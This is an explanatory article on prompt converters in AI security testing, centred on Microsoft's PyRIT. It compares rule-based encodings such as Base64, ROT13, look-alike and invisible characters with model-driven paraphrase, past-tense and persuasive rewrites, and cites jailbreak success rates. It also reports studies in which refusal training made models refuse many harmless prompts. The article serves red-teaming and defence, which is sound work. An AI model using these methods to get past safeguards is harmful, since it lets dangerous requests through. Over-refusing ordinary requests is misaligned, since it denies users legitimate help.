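# Rewriting test prompts with a language model or with fixed rules in AI security testing

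## What is a prompt converter, and what are the two kinds?

Developers train and configure AI systems to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out whether its safeguards work. Testers used to do much of this by hand, pasting prompts from a spreadsheet into a chat window. Software now does most of it, sending hundreds or thousands of requests, storing the replies and grading each one.

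A prompt converter is the part of an AI security testing program that changes a prompt before the program sends it. It might encode the prompt in Base64 (a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols), translate it into French, or paraphrase it in a more formal tone. The two kinds are rule-based transforms, which follow a fixed procedure without calling a language model, and model-driven rewrites, which pass the prompt to a language model with an instruction to reword it.

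Microsoft's *PyRIT* (Python Risk Identification Tool), an open-source toolkit that the company's AI Red Team builds with outside contributors, includes a large collection of both kinds. Microsoft's *Converters*, a guide from May 2026, lists 82 converters, of which 63 take text and return text and the rest handle images, audio, video and files. Some names and settings may have changed since then. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 with a reworked architecture, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, and by early December the current release was 1.2.1.

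### One prompt from start to finish

A test begins with a seed prompt, which is the original request. In Microsoft's guide, the seed prompt is a harmless one, "tell me how to cut down a tree". Two converters then change it in turn. The first sends it to a language model, GPT-4o, which returns the variation "Can you explain the steps to fell a tree?" The model that does this rewording is the helper model (PyRIT's term is "converter target", and other sources call it the attacker model). The second converter puts a hyphen between the letters of each word, so the finished prompt begins "C-a-n y-o-u".

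Applying converters in sequence like this is called stacking, and the order matters. Microsoft points out that if the hyphens had come first, the helper model would have had to write a variation of a string of hyphenated letters.

The changed prompt goes to the target model, which is whatever the tester wants to examine, either a language model alone or a whole application that contains one. In an August 2025 Talk Python podcast interview, *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, Roman Lutz, an engineer on Microsoft's AI Red Team, argued for testing the whole application. A product team may tell testers that its chat app uses a new version of a model when somebody forgot to switch the app to it. Testing that model alone would then examine a version that no customer uses.

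The judge, called a scorer in PyRIT, comes last and decides whether the target refused or complied. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the toolkit, allows the scorer to be a simple rule, a conventional machine-learning classifier or a generative model. A person can also be the judge. The tree example has no judge, so PyRIT reports its outcome as "undetermined".

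Compliance means a response that gives substantial help with the harmful request. A target can reply at length without either refusing or helping, so PyRIT lets testers combine checks so that a reply counts as a success for the attacker only if it is not a refusal and a separate check finds harmful content in it. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts that the judge counts as having drawn compliance. If 30 prompts out of 200 draw compliance, the rate is 15 per cent.

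Any mistake by the judge affects that rate directly. Lutz called scoring arguably one of the hardest problems in automated red teaming, and saw little use in a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time, because somebody then has to read everything again. The rate also has a weakness that no judge can fix, because a target that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score of zero. The harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on matched benign prompts, can be used to identify such a target. A system that refuses everything has a harm gap of zero, and only a negative gap is worse.

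PyRIT stores both the seed prompt and its converted version, partly because a database full of Base64 is painful to read, as Lutz said from experience. Lopez Munoz and colleagues also note that the record matters most for converters whose output varies, because running them again may not produce the same converted prompt.

### Why testers change the prompt at all

A system may refuse a request in one form and answer it in another. Dreadnode, which makes AI security tools, gives the usual explanation that developers probably do most of their safety training on English text in ordinary formatting, so the training tends to be weaker for other languages and formats. This is a vendor's reasoning, not a measurement, though it fits what Microsoft's testers report.

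Encoding a prompt can also get it past the separate content filter that many products put in front of the model. Lutz suggested that such filters often look for English. ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turns the tree request into "gryy zr ubj gb phg qbja n gerr", which contains no suspicious English words for a filter to find. The encoded request is useful to an attacker only if the target model can decode it.

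Many of PyRIT's converters began as tricks that testers found by hand. Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for the same team, told Talk Python that when a tester notices that some change of form works, an engineer turns it into code, and the team can then try it across thousands of prompts. If a new model resembles an older one, the team might guess that Base64 and foreign languages are worth trying, run both, and have people investigate wherever the results suggest a weakness. Westerhoff added that some well-known tricks from earlier years hardly work any more.

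### Telling the two kinds apart

Microsoft divides PyRIT's text converters into "Non-LLM" converters, which encode or obfuscate text, and "LLM-based" converters, which call a large language model (LLM) to translate text, vary it or change its tone. In PyRIT's code, a converter that needs a helper model takes a setting named converter_target. By this test, at least 13 of the 63 text-to-text converters use a model, and most of the others apply fixed rules.

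If a converter always returns the same output for the same prompt, another tester can rebuild the whole test from the seed prompts and the converter's name.

Converters also differ in whether their output can be turned back into the original prompt. If it can, the converter has lost no information, and the changed prompt still contains everything requested in the seed prompt. Intent preservation means that the request stays the same after conversion. A program can check this for a reversible code by decoding the output, but for a paraphrase, a person or a model has to compare the two versions and make a judgment.

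The table sorts ten of PyRIT's converters. The entries on model calls and randomness come from Microsoft's reference pages, and those on recovery follow from how each converter works.

| Converter | What it does | Calls a language model? | Same output every time? | Original recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Writes the text in Base64 | No | Yes | Yes |
| ROT13 | Moves each letter 13 places | No | Yes | Yes |
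| Flip | Reverses the order of the characters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Morse | Writes the text in Morse code | No | Yes | Mostly; not capitals or unsupported characters |
| First letter | Keeps one letter per word | No | Yes | No |
| Random capitals | Capitalises a chosen share of the characters | No | Only at 100 per cent | The words, but not their original capitals |
| Math obfuscation | Turns each character into a line of algebra | No | Only with a fixed random seed | Yes, apart from line breaks |
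| Translation | Puts the prompt into another language | Yes | Not guaranteed | Approximately |
| Tense | Moves the prompt into the past or future | Yes | Not guaranteed | Approximately |
| Variation | Paraphrases the prompt | Yes | Not guaranteed | No |

### Cases that blur the line

Not all rules are repeatable and reversible, so one question can't replace the three. Random capitalisation, for example, uses a random number generator and no language model. With the share of capitals set at 25 per cent, PyRIT turned the seed prompt into "tell me HOw tO cut down a tree", and another run would probably put the capitals elsewhere. At PyRIT's default setting of 100 per cent, every letter becomes a capital, so whether the converter is repeatable depends on its setting. This is also true of leetspeak, the old internet habit of writing "3" for "e" and "0" for "o". PyRIT's leetspeak converter uses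 one fixed substitution per character by default, but a tester can set it to choose among several at random.

The math converter replaces each character X with an identity of the form X = nX − (n − 1)X. It picks n at random, from 2 to 9 by default, so the letter t might become t = 5t − 4t in one run and t = 8t − 7t in the next. Microsoft describes the result as "deterministic, reversible". It is reversible, since every version decodes to the same letter, but it is deterministic only if the tester supplies a random number generator with a fixed starting point.

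Randomness can also enter earlier, when a tool chooses which encoding to apply. LangWatch, which makes a testing tool for AI agents, calls its encodings deterministic and "zero-cost (no LLM calls)". Each encoding fits that description, but the tool can choose at random which one to apply to which message. Repeating the test therefore also requires a record of those choices.

Some rules discard information, so a rule can be perfectly repeatable and still fail to preserve the request. The first-letter converter reduces "tell me how to cut down a tree" to "t m h t c d a t", which also fits "teach me how to carve ducks and turkeys". A target that answers with advice on carving poultry has neither refused the seed prompt nor complied with it. Other converters lose less. The NATO alphabet converter in PyRIT (Alfa, Bravo and so on) ignores everything that is not a letter, so it drops any numbers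 in the request. PyRIT's character-spacing converter strips out punctuation.

Translation is hard to classify for another reason. A dedicated machine-translation system is a neural network, so it isn't a fixed rule like ROT13. But its developers trained it to translate, not to converse or decline requests, so it will normally translate a harmful sentence as readily as a harmless one. It therefore usually avoids the biggest problem with model-driven rewriting, which is that the helper model may refuse. PyRIT's translation converter uses a general language model, so it counts as a model-driven rewrite.

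PyRIT can also translate in both directions. In one of Microsoft's examples, a converter translates "What is the capital of France?" into French, the target answers in French, and a response converter translates the answer back into English for the judge or a human reader. Translating text back can recover its meaning but not necessarily its original words, which is why the table has "approximately" for translation.

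A changed prompt's appearance is a poor guide to which kind of converter produced it. Microsoft gives leetspeak as a possible "language" for the translation converter, which uses a helper model, but a fixed table can produce much the same string of digits and letters. Similarly, one converter creates typing errors by swapping characters according to a rule, while another asks a language model to insert them. Only the converters that use a helper model can fail because that model refuses the request. Testers can also stack the two kinds. The tree example used a model's rewrite followed by a rule that added hyphens. The hyphens were predictable, but the stack wasn't repeatable because the model's paraphrase might change.

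### Converters and attack loops

A converter changes a prompt in a single pass and receives no information about the target's reply. PyRIT's translation converter makes up to three retries by default, but these are retries of the conversion and don't depend on whether the target refused.

An attack loop uses the target's reply to write the next prompt. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes the basic version, in which a language model controlled by the tester writes a prompt, the target responds, and a judge checks the response against the objective. If the objective is not met, the model writes another prompt based on that response, and the loop continues until it succeeds or reaches a turn limit. More elaborate loops backtrack after a refusal and try another approach, or build a tree of candidate prompts and discard the weak branches.

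In one sample run, limited to two turns, the objective was to obtain instructions for an incendiary weapon. The controlling model first asked for a "fiery drink", and the target gave a recipe for a spicy margarita. The next prompt referred to that answer, said it was not what the user had hoped for, and named the weapon. The target refused, and PyRIT recorded a failure. In its first reply, the target neither refused nor complied, so a judge that only looked for refusals would have misclassified that reply.

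Loops differ from converters in their use of feedback, not in the number of messages they send. PyRIT also has attacks that send a fixed sequence of prompts over several turns, with no second model and no revision. Feedback makes results harder to compare. A loop with ten turns has up to ten chances to find a wording that works, while a converter that runs once has one, so a higher attack success rate for the loop may be due as much to the extra attempts as to better rewording. According to Microsoft, multi-turn attacks tend to draw out harmful answers more reliably than single-turn ones, but they need more requests and, if they are adaptive, a second model.

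Testers can combine the two. Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe a loop in which one model writes each message and converters then alter it before it reaches the target. A Base64 prompt in a test log may therefore have started as a seed prompt that a person wrote or as a language model's fourth attempt after three refusals, and testers can tell which only from the stored original.

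## How do rule-based transforms work?

A rule-based transform changes a prompt's characters by a procedure that does not depend on their meaning. The steps are the same for harmless and harmful prompts, so "Tell me how to cut down a tree" can stand in for a harmful request here.

### Letter shifts

The simplest rules swap each letter for another letter. Number the alphabet from a = 0 to z = 25. A Caesar cipher with shift k replaces the letter numbered x with the letter numbered

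E(x) = (x + k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, so a shift that runs past z carries on from a. With k = 3, in an example from Dreadnode, "hello" becomes "khoor". The same shift turns the tree sentence into "whoo ph krz wr fxw grzq d wuhh", and moving every letter back by 3 restores it.

ROT13 is the shift with k = 13. The letter t is number 19, and 19 + 13 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 6, the number of g. "Tree" therefore comes out as "gerr". A second application brings the total shift to 26, a full turn of the alphabet:

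E(E(x)) = (x + 13 + 13) mod 26 = (x + 26) mod 26 = x

Shifting each letter by 13 both encodes and decodes a text, because doing it twice moves each letter 26 places, back to where it started. The only other shift with this property is zero, since applying a shift of k twice restores the text only if 2k is a multiple of 26. Applying a shift of 3 twice, for example, gives a shift of 6.

Atbash, another old cipher, swaps a with z, b with y and so on. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, this is A(x) = 25 − x. Applying it twice also restores the original text, because 25 − (25 − x) = x.

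These ciphers defeat a search for particular words, but they are easy to break. A reader has only 25 shifts to try, the spaces stay where they were, and double letters stay double, as when "tree" becomes "gerr".

Tools differ in how they treat digits. ROT13 changes only letters, according to the documentation of garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. The "30" in a request about a 30-metre tree would therefore stay unchanged. PyRIT's Caesar converter also shifts digits, but only if the shift is below 10. Its Atbash converter swaps 0 with 9, 1 with 8 and so on, so Microsoft's sample text "Hello 123" becomes "Svool 876". Because of these differences, two reports of a "Caesar cipher" test may describe different prompts.

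### Base64

Base64 works on the bits that store the text. Each character of the tree sentence takes up one byte, which is eight bits. Base64 splits these bits into groups of six. Six bits can take 2⁶ = 64 values, and Base64 assigns each value a printable character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63. The smallest number divisible by both 8 and 6 is 24, so every 24 bits, or three bytes, become four characters.

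The first three letters of the sentence go through these steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | t, e, l |
| Three bytes of eight bits | 01110100 01100101 01101100 |
| The same 24 bits in groups of six | 011101 000110 010101 101100 |
| The groups as numbers | 29, 6, 21, 44 |
| Base64 characters | d, G, V, s |

With its spaces, the sentence is 30 bytes long. That makes ten groups of three, and so 40 characters:

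dGVsbCBtZSBob3cgdG8gY3V0IGRvd24gYSB0cmVl

If the length in bytes is not a multiple of three, the rule pads the last group with equals signs. Adding a question mark to the end of the sentence would make it 31 bytes long, and its Base64 version would have 44 characters and end in "Pw==".

The encoding hides the spaces between words, and a word's encoded form depends on its position in the text. "Tree" alone becomes "dHJlZQ==", but that string doesn't appear in the encoded sentence because the "t" is grouped with the "a" and the space before it. A filter that searched for the Base64 form of a forbidden word would need to allow for three starting positions, so it is simpler to decode the text first.

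Other encodings of the same bytes are longer. The sentence takes 48 characters in Base32 and 60 in hexadecimal. PyRIT's binary converter uses 16 digits per character by default, so it produces 480 digits, half of which are unnecessary zeros for ordinary English text.

### Look-alike characters and inserted separators

Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, has separate numbers for the Latin a and the Cyrillic а, though most fonts draw them identically. If a converter replaces one with the other, a person sees no change, but a program that searches for the exact word does not find it. A common clean-up step, Unicode compatibility normalisation, turns some look-alikes, such as mathematical bold letters, back into ordinary ones. It does not change the Cyrillic а, which is a distinct letter, so a defender also needs a table of look-alikes.

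Separators break up words without changing their letters. PyRIT's hyphen rule turns "cut down a tree" into "c-u-t d-o-w-n a t-r-e-e". Deleting the hyphens restores these words, but it would also delete the original hyphen in "old-growth tree". A decoder that keeps every second character of each word, starting with the first, avoids this mistake. Another converter puts an invisible zero-width space between each pair of adjacent characters. This adds 29 characters to "tell me how to cut down a tree", but the sentence looks the same on screen.

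Invisible characters can also encode the whole message. Promptfoo's *Other Encodings*, another testing tool's documentation page, describes a rule that maps each byte to one of 256 invisible characters and attaches the sequence to an emoji, which is all a reader would see. A program can reverse the mapping to recover the message exactly.

A rule can change only part of a prompt. PyRIT can apply many of its converters to chosen words. For example, applying ROT13 only to "tree" in "tell me how to cut down a tree" gives "tell me how to cut down a gerr". This hides the word from a filter and leaves the target much less to decode. The target can also infer the word from the rest of the sentence.

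### What a fixed rule guarantees

A rule-based transform can't refuse a prompt, because it doesn't call a language model, but it can fail with an error. For example, PyRIT's binary converter checks that each character fits into the chosen number of bits. The Cyrillic а is number 1,072 in Unicode, and eight bits only go up to 255, so a stack of transforms that replaced the Latin a with this look-alike and then converted the text to eight-bit binary would stop with an error.

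A rule with no random choices gives the same output every time. Microsoft has published results from two runs of the tree sentence through the same converters. The ROT13, binary and first-letter results are identical. The random capitals differ, and so does the ASCII art (letters drawn with punctuation marks), because the ASCII art converter picks a random font by default. The helper model's paraphrase also changed, from "the steps for felling a tree" to "the steps to fell a tree".

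A fixed rule gives the same output for the same prompt only while its code stays the same. Microsoft's *Using Prompt Converters* describes an older version of PyRIT whose hyphen rule also put hyphens around the spaces between words. Its output began "C-a-n- -y", while the current version's begins "C-a-n y". The leetspeak transform in garak also varies between runs, while PyRIT's does not by default. A test record therefore needs the tool's version and settings, plus the random seed if there is one.

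Many rules also have an exact inverse. A rule has one only if no two prompts produce the same output, because otherwise a decoder could not determine which prompt the tester started with.

| Rule | The tree sentence after conversion | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar, shift of 3 | whoo ph krz wr fxw grzq d wuhh | Shift back by 3 |
| ROT13 | gryy zr ubj gb phg qbja n gerr | Apply ROT13 again |
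| Atbash | gvoo nv sld gl xfg wldm z givv | Apply Atbash again |
| Base64 | dGVsbCBtZSBob3cgdG8gY3V0IGRvd24gYSB0cmVl | Put the bits back into groups of eight |
| Hyphens | t-e-l-l m-e h-o-w … t-r-e-e | Remove the added hyphens |
| First letters | t m h t c d a t | Impossible |

Like ROT13, the first-letter converter follows a fixed rule, but it keeps only 8 of the sentence's 23 letters. Many other requests therefore produce the same string, and a more capable model would be no better at working out which one the tester meant.

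A rule can lose important information from some prompts but not others. The NATO alphabet converter turns the tree sentence into "Tango Echo Lima Lima Mike Echo" and so on. This removes the word breaks, but a reader can easily work out where they were. The converter also drops digits, so requests about a 3-metre tree and a 30-metre tree come out identical.

Some rules barely change the text. URL encoding turns the spaces in the tree sentence into "%20" and leaves every word readable. Quoted-printable, an email format that garak includes among its encodings, doesn't alter plain English characters, so the tree sentence would stay the same. A target that refused it would be refusing an ordinary English request.

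### The target has to decode the text

A target model that can't read an encoded request can't comply with it or knowingly refuse it. For example, a model that can't decode ROT13 may reply that the text is garbled, guess at its meaning and answer a different question, or decline because the message looks suspicious.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent 32 harmful prompts in various forms to three models from spring 2023. They labelled the replies by hand, marking a reply "unclear" if the model had not understood the prompt or had answered off topic. With ROT13, 62 per cent of GPT-4's replies and 91 per cent of those from Anthropic's Claude v1.3 were unclear. With Base64, the results varied with the model's capability. When the prompt announced the encoding and asked for a reply in Base64, 91 per cent of the replies from the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo were unclear, and none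 of GPT-4's were. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a harmless control prompt, which suggests that it was unable to read Base64 rather than being cautious.

Newer models can generally decode more, but small ones can still fail. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could not read Base64, though they could mostly read look-alike characters. A tester can check whether the target reads an encoding by sending the encoded tree sentence first. If the reply contains no advice about felling trees, the tester will learn little about the target's safeguards from harmful prompts in the same encoding.

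Testers often add ordinary text, called a template, to name the encoding and ask the target to decode what follows. PyRIT has a separate converter for this. Its templates either name the encoding or only request decoding, and it picks one at random unless the tester supplies one. The Caesar, Atbash and Morse converters add a description of the cipher and an encoded example only if the tester asks for them, while the math converter adds a hint and a request to decode by default. A tester who compares Morse with math obfuscation at the default settings is therefore also comparing a prompt without decoding instructions to one with them.

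A template makes the target more likely to decode the text, but it also changes the test. The announcement is in plain English, so a filter that can't read Base64 can still detect a request to decode something. Some templates also press the target to act on the decoded text. Zhang and colleagues found that a template can change how often a model refuses even when nothing in the prompt is encoded.

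Decoding a request is also different from complying with it. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes a test in which PyRIT encodes a harmful text, asks the target to decode it, and scores whether the text appears in the reply. In a sample run, GPT-4o returned the text in 18 of 20 Base64 attempts. This is a reasonable test when the text itself is harmful, as with the slurs and snippets of malicious web code that the scenario uses by default. It doesn't measure compliance with a request, because a target can decode the Base64 and print "tell me how to cut down a tree" without explaining how to do it. The garak scanner has one set of tests for whether the target repeats the decoded text and another for whether it acts on a decoded instruction.

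### Mismatched generalisation

The usual reason for running these tests comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed in 2023 that safety training may cover fewer forms of input than the model can understand, which they called mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from a very large and varied body of text, which includes enough Base64 for a large model to learn the encoding. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller set of examples that probably contains little or no Base64. The model can therefore understand an encoded request that it has not learned to refuse.

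(The paper describes Base64 as turning each byte into three characters, which is a slip. Its own example turns 45 bytes into 60 characters, the usual three to four.)

The comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 fits this account. GPT-4 answered some harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in English. Base64 posed little danger to the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow instructions written in it. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem, because safety training has to cover each new ability.

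The researchers could only infer that the training data lacked encoded requests, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published it. GPT-4 also refused about two-thirds of the Base64 prompts, so its safety training must have carried over to encoded requests to some extent. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described mismatched generalisation as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that these failures may occur because training on limited data ties refusals too closely to the patterns in that data.

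Wei and colleagues applied similar reasoning to the filters around a model. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request or answer written in it. The encodings that matter most to a defender are those the target model can decode and the filter can't.

Besides codes, they listed other ways to move a request outside the range of safety training, including replacing sensitive words with synonyms, such as "pilfer" for "steal", and translating the prompt into another language. A fixed table can substitute synonyms crudely, but choosing words that suit the sentence usually takes a language model.

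## How does a language model rewrite a test prompt?

A language model rewrites a test prompt according to a written instruction. Two converters that work this way may share nearly all their code and differ only in the instruction.

### The procedure

Microsoft's *Converters with LLMs*, an older PyRIT guide, uses the harmless seed prompt "tell me about the history of the united states of america". Suppose a tester wants an angry version. The tester chooses the tone template, an instruction with a blank for the tone, and supplies "angry" as the parameter. The program fills in the blank, sends the instruction and the seed prompt to the helper model, and reads the reply.

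```
rewrite(seed_prompt, template, parameter, helper_model, max_attempts):
    instruction = template with parameter filled in
    repeat up to max_attempts times:
        reply = helper_model(instruction, seed_prompt)
        if reply has the expected format:
            return the rewritten prompt found in reply
    stop with an error
```

The program then passes the rewritten prompt to the next converter in the stack or, if there isn't one, to the target.

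The helper model has to reword the seed prompt rather than answer it, even though the prompt looks like a question. If the prompt asks for a short history of the United States, for example, a helper that makes this mistake will return the history. A good instruction therefore asks for only the rewritten request, which also discourages openings such as "Here is an angrier version".

Testers can replace a converter's default template. Microsoft's guide replaces the paraphrase converter's template with one that softens the request. The softened version of a question about an illegal drug no longer names the drug.

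Some converters request the helper model's reply in JSON, a structured format that lets a program find the rewritten prompt by its label. If the JSON is malformed, PyRIT resends the request immediately, making up to ten attempts in total by default, according to Microsoft's *Resiliency and Retry*. After an empty reply, or an error saying that the tester has sent too many requests, it waits before trying again, and the wait grows from 5 seconds to as much as 220. It doesn't retry after an unknown error or a failed login, because retrying wouldn't help.

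A helper model's refusal can reach the target as if it were a rewritten prompt. A format check may not catch the refusal, because it doesn't examine the reply's content and a refusal can be valid JSON. A converter that accepts plain text has no format to check.

### Why the wording varies

A language model writes in small units called tokens, many of which are whole words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the less likely tokens get chosen. If token i has probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

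qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens.

Suppose a helper model has written "Can you explain the steps" and gives "to" a probability of 0.6 and "for" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, it writes "for" in about four runs out of ten. At 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so "to" rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "to" approaches 1. Each choice also affects the words that follow, since "to" leads to "fell a tree" and "for" leads to "felling a tree". PyRIT's two published paraphrases of the tree request differ in just this way.

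Sampling is also why retrying immediately can fix a malformed reply. A helper model that always chose the most likely token would probably make the same mistake again.

Some researchers have tried to reduce this variation, while others have made use of it. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had its helper model always choose the most likely token, to reduce the effect of chance on the results. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) set the temperature to 1, generated 20 rewrites of each harmful request, and counted the attack as successful if any of them drew an unsafe reply. Against GPT-4o, the first rewrite succeeded for 57 per cent of requests, and at least one of the 20 succeeded for 88 per cent.

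If every request had the same 57 per cent chance of success on every attempt, about 92 per cent of requests would have succeeded within three attempts (1 − 0.43³). The success rate after twenty attempts was lower than that, so some requests must have failed with nearly every rewording. The target also ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the later successes may have come from randomness in its replies rather than from better wording.

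### What each family of rewrite changes

Most rewrites by a language model belong to one of six families. The outputs in the table are Microsoft's, and all but the first are rewrites of the request about United States history.

| Family | What it should change | What it should keep | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Words and sentence structure | The request and its details | "Can you explain the steps to fell a tree?" |
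| Noise | Spelling, spacing or grammar | Recognisable words | "tel me abbout th histoory of the UnitedSttes of america." |
| Translation | The language | The meaning | "parle-moi de l'histoire des États-Unis d'Amérique" |
| Tense | When the events take place | The information requested | "In a distant future, how will scholars reminisce about the history of …" |
| Tone or style | The speaker's attitude | The request | "Why don't you sit down and let me drill the entire history …" |
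| Persuasion | The reasons given for answering | The request | None for this example |

*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) compared five models and found that they tended to make a text less persuasive when asked only to paraphrase it. Because a paraphrase may not be neutral, a tester who wants to know what persuasion adds should compare the persuasive version with the original seed prompt as well as with a paraphrase.

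The noise example shows that a helper model can miss the number of errors requested. The default for PyRIT's converter is five, according to the toolkit's reference page, Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter*, but the output has six if the missing space counts as one. The helper model also made corrections, capitalising "United" and "States" and adding a full stop. A fixed rule for swapping letters would have followed its settings exactly. Microsoft generally prefers a fixed rule where one can do the job, because calling a helper model is much slower.

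The French translation keeps the whole request. French, unlike English, has both a familiar and a formal "you", and the translation uses the familiar one. Another PyRIT converter mixes several languages in one sentence, and its output was "tell mir sobre the histoire de the uni estados de america". The eleven words are in their original order, but they are now a mixture of English, German, Spanish and French.

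The other two history examples changed more than they should have. The far-future version is about how scholars will look back on American history, so a target could answer it with a paragraph about historians and hardly any history. The angry version is no longer a request. Its speaker offers to drill the history into the listener's head and then adds, "You seriously don't know about this already?! Ridiculous!" "Just tell me the history of the United States already!" would have kept the request while sounding angry. Such changes of meaning also affect how a judge should score the reply.

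Some converters that call a helper model are not meant to preserve the request. One PyRIT converter, which generates malicious questions, turned the history request into a question about using historical narratives to serve particular agendas. That question may be a useful new test, but it doesn't measure how the target handles the seed prompt.

### Past-tense rewrites and refusal training

The tense converter goes back to Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2024 study. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did these things in the past, and saw little value in using a stronger model for such a simple change. GPT-4o complied with 1 per cent of the direct requests, but past-tense rewrites succeeded for 88 per cent and future-tense rewrites for 61 per cent. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, past-tense rewrites succeeded for 53 per cent and future-tense rewrites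 for 5 per cent. Other testing tools have since adopted the idea. For example, the security company Mend.io lists a past-tense rewrite in *Variation Types*.

The difference between past and future tense persisted in models from late 2025. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in English and Hausa, a West African language. The models gave unsafe answers to 84.4 per cent of the past-tense prompts, 60.0 per cent of the present-tense ones and 42.8 per cent of the future-tense ones. The present-tense rate is far above GPT-4o's 1 per cent in the earlier study, but the prompts were new and included milder offences, such as cheating in exams. Some past-tense versions also added a date, such as "5 years ago", so tense was not the only change.

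Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests rewritten in the past tense, but it may then refuse harmless requests too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations. They tested it on 50 other harmful requests and on 100 harmless prompts about similar topics. The original model had an attack success rate of 74 per cent and refused 3 per cent of the harmless prompts. When refusals made up 2 per cent of the training mix, the attack success rate was 24 per cent and the model refused 6 per cent of the harmless prompts. At 5 per cent, no attack succeeded, but the model refused 22 per cent of the harmless prompts. At 30 per cent, it refused 61 per cent of them.

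The same remedy gave uneven results on four open models. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) trained each model on a mix with 5 per cent refusals, then on one with 30 per cent. Each cell below gives the percentage before training, after training on the 5 per cent mix and after training on the 30 per cent mix.

| Model | Past-tense attack success rate | Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful |
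|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 → 21 → 3 | 28.9 → 50.8 → 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 → 47 → 0 | 12.9 → 38.8 → 98.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 → 0 → 0 | 70.5 → 89.0 → 94.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 → 21 → 8 | 43.5 → 57.9 → 91.8 |

With the 30 per cent mix, Qwen2.5 stopped answering the past-tense attacks, but it also refused nearly every harmless prompt in the second test. The 5 per cent mix worked completely on Gemma 2 but hardly at all on Qwen2.5, and it cut Gemma 2's score on a general-knowledge test from 72.2 to 43.1. Park and colleagues proposed a more targeted method, which first adjusts the internal components they had linked to the past-tense failures and then retrains the model. It reduced Llama's attack success rate to 8 per cent, but the model still refused 66.8 per cent of the harmless prompts.

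A later study, *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), suggests that tense is not the only grammatical change that helps harmful requests succeed. The study used a helper model to rewrite 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including questions, statements and conditionals, and tested them on 16 open models. The conditional form was the most successful on all 16. Compared with plain commands, it raised the share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries by 15 to 71 percentage points.

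The researchers also looked at what drove refusals in one small model, Gemma 2 2B. They found an internal feature that responds to commands and strengthened it while the model read harmful requests that were not phrased as commands. The model then refused every request it had previously answered. Strengthening randomly chosen features led to refusal only 18 per cent of the time on average. Refusal in this model therefore depended partly on whether the request looked like a command.

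A tense converter that turns "tell me how to cut down a tree" into "how did people cut down trees?" changes a command into a question as well as changing the tense. Gemma 2 2B complied with none of the 100 harmful commands, 11 of the present-tense questions and 17 of the past-tense ones, so most of the apparent effect of the past tense in that model came from asking a question. A tester can separate the two effects by also sending a present-tense question, such as "how do people cut down trees?"

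Klerings and colleagues found that three public training datasets contained far more commands than other grammatical forms. Training on a more varied set cut the worst-case attack success rate from 85 to 8 per cent without harming the model's general abilities. This is more promising than adding refusals for one tense at a time, since a tester can always ask a helper model for another form.

### Persuasive rewrites

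The persuasion converter comes from Zeng and colleagues, who collected 40 persuasion techniques from fields such as psychology and marketing and grouped them into 13 strategies. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to apply the techniques, partly because standard models often refused to reword harmful requests.

PyRIT offers five of the 40 persuasion techniques. Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_converter.PersuasionConverter* defines them as citing an authority, citing an expert, using data, arguing logically, and misrepresenting the speaker or the issue. A version of the tree request that cites experts might read, "Arborists say that poor technique causes most felling accidents, so please tell me how to cut down a tree." This keeps the wording of the request and puts a reason in front of it. The reason need not be true, because the helper model can make up evidence to suit the technique.

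Zeng and colleagues reported success rates above 92 per cent for persuasive rewrites on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with up to ten trials per request. Persuasion has worked much less often on recent models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried one persuasive rewrite for each of 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. The success rate was 3.00 per cent on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63 per cent on Fable 5.1.

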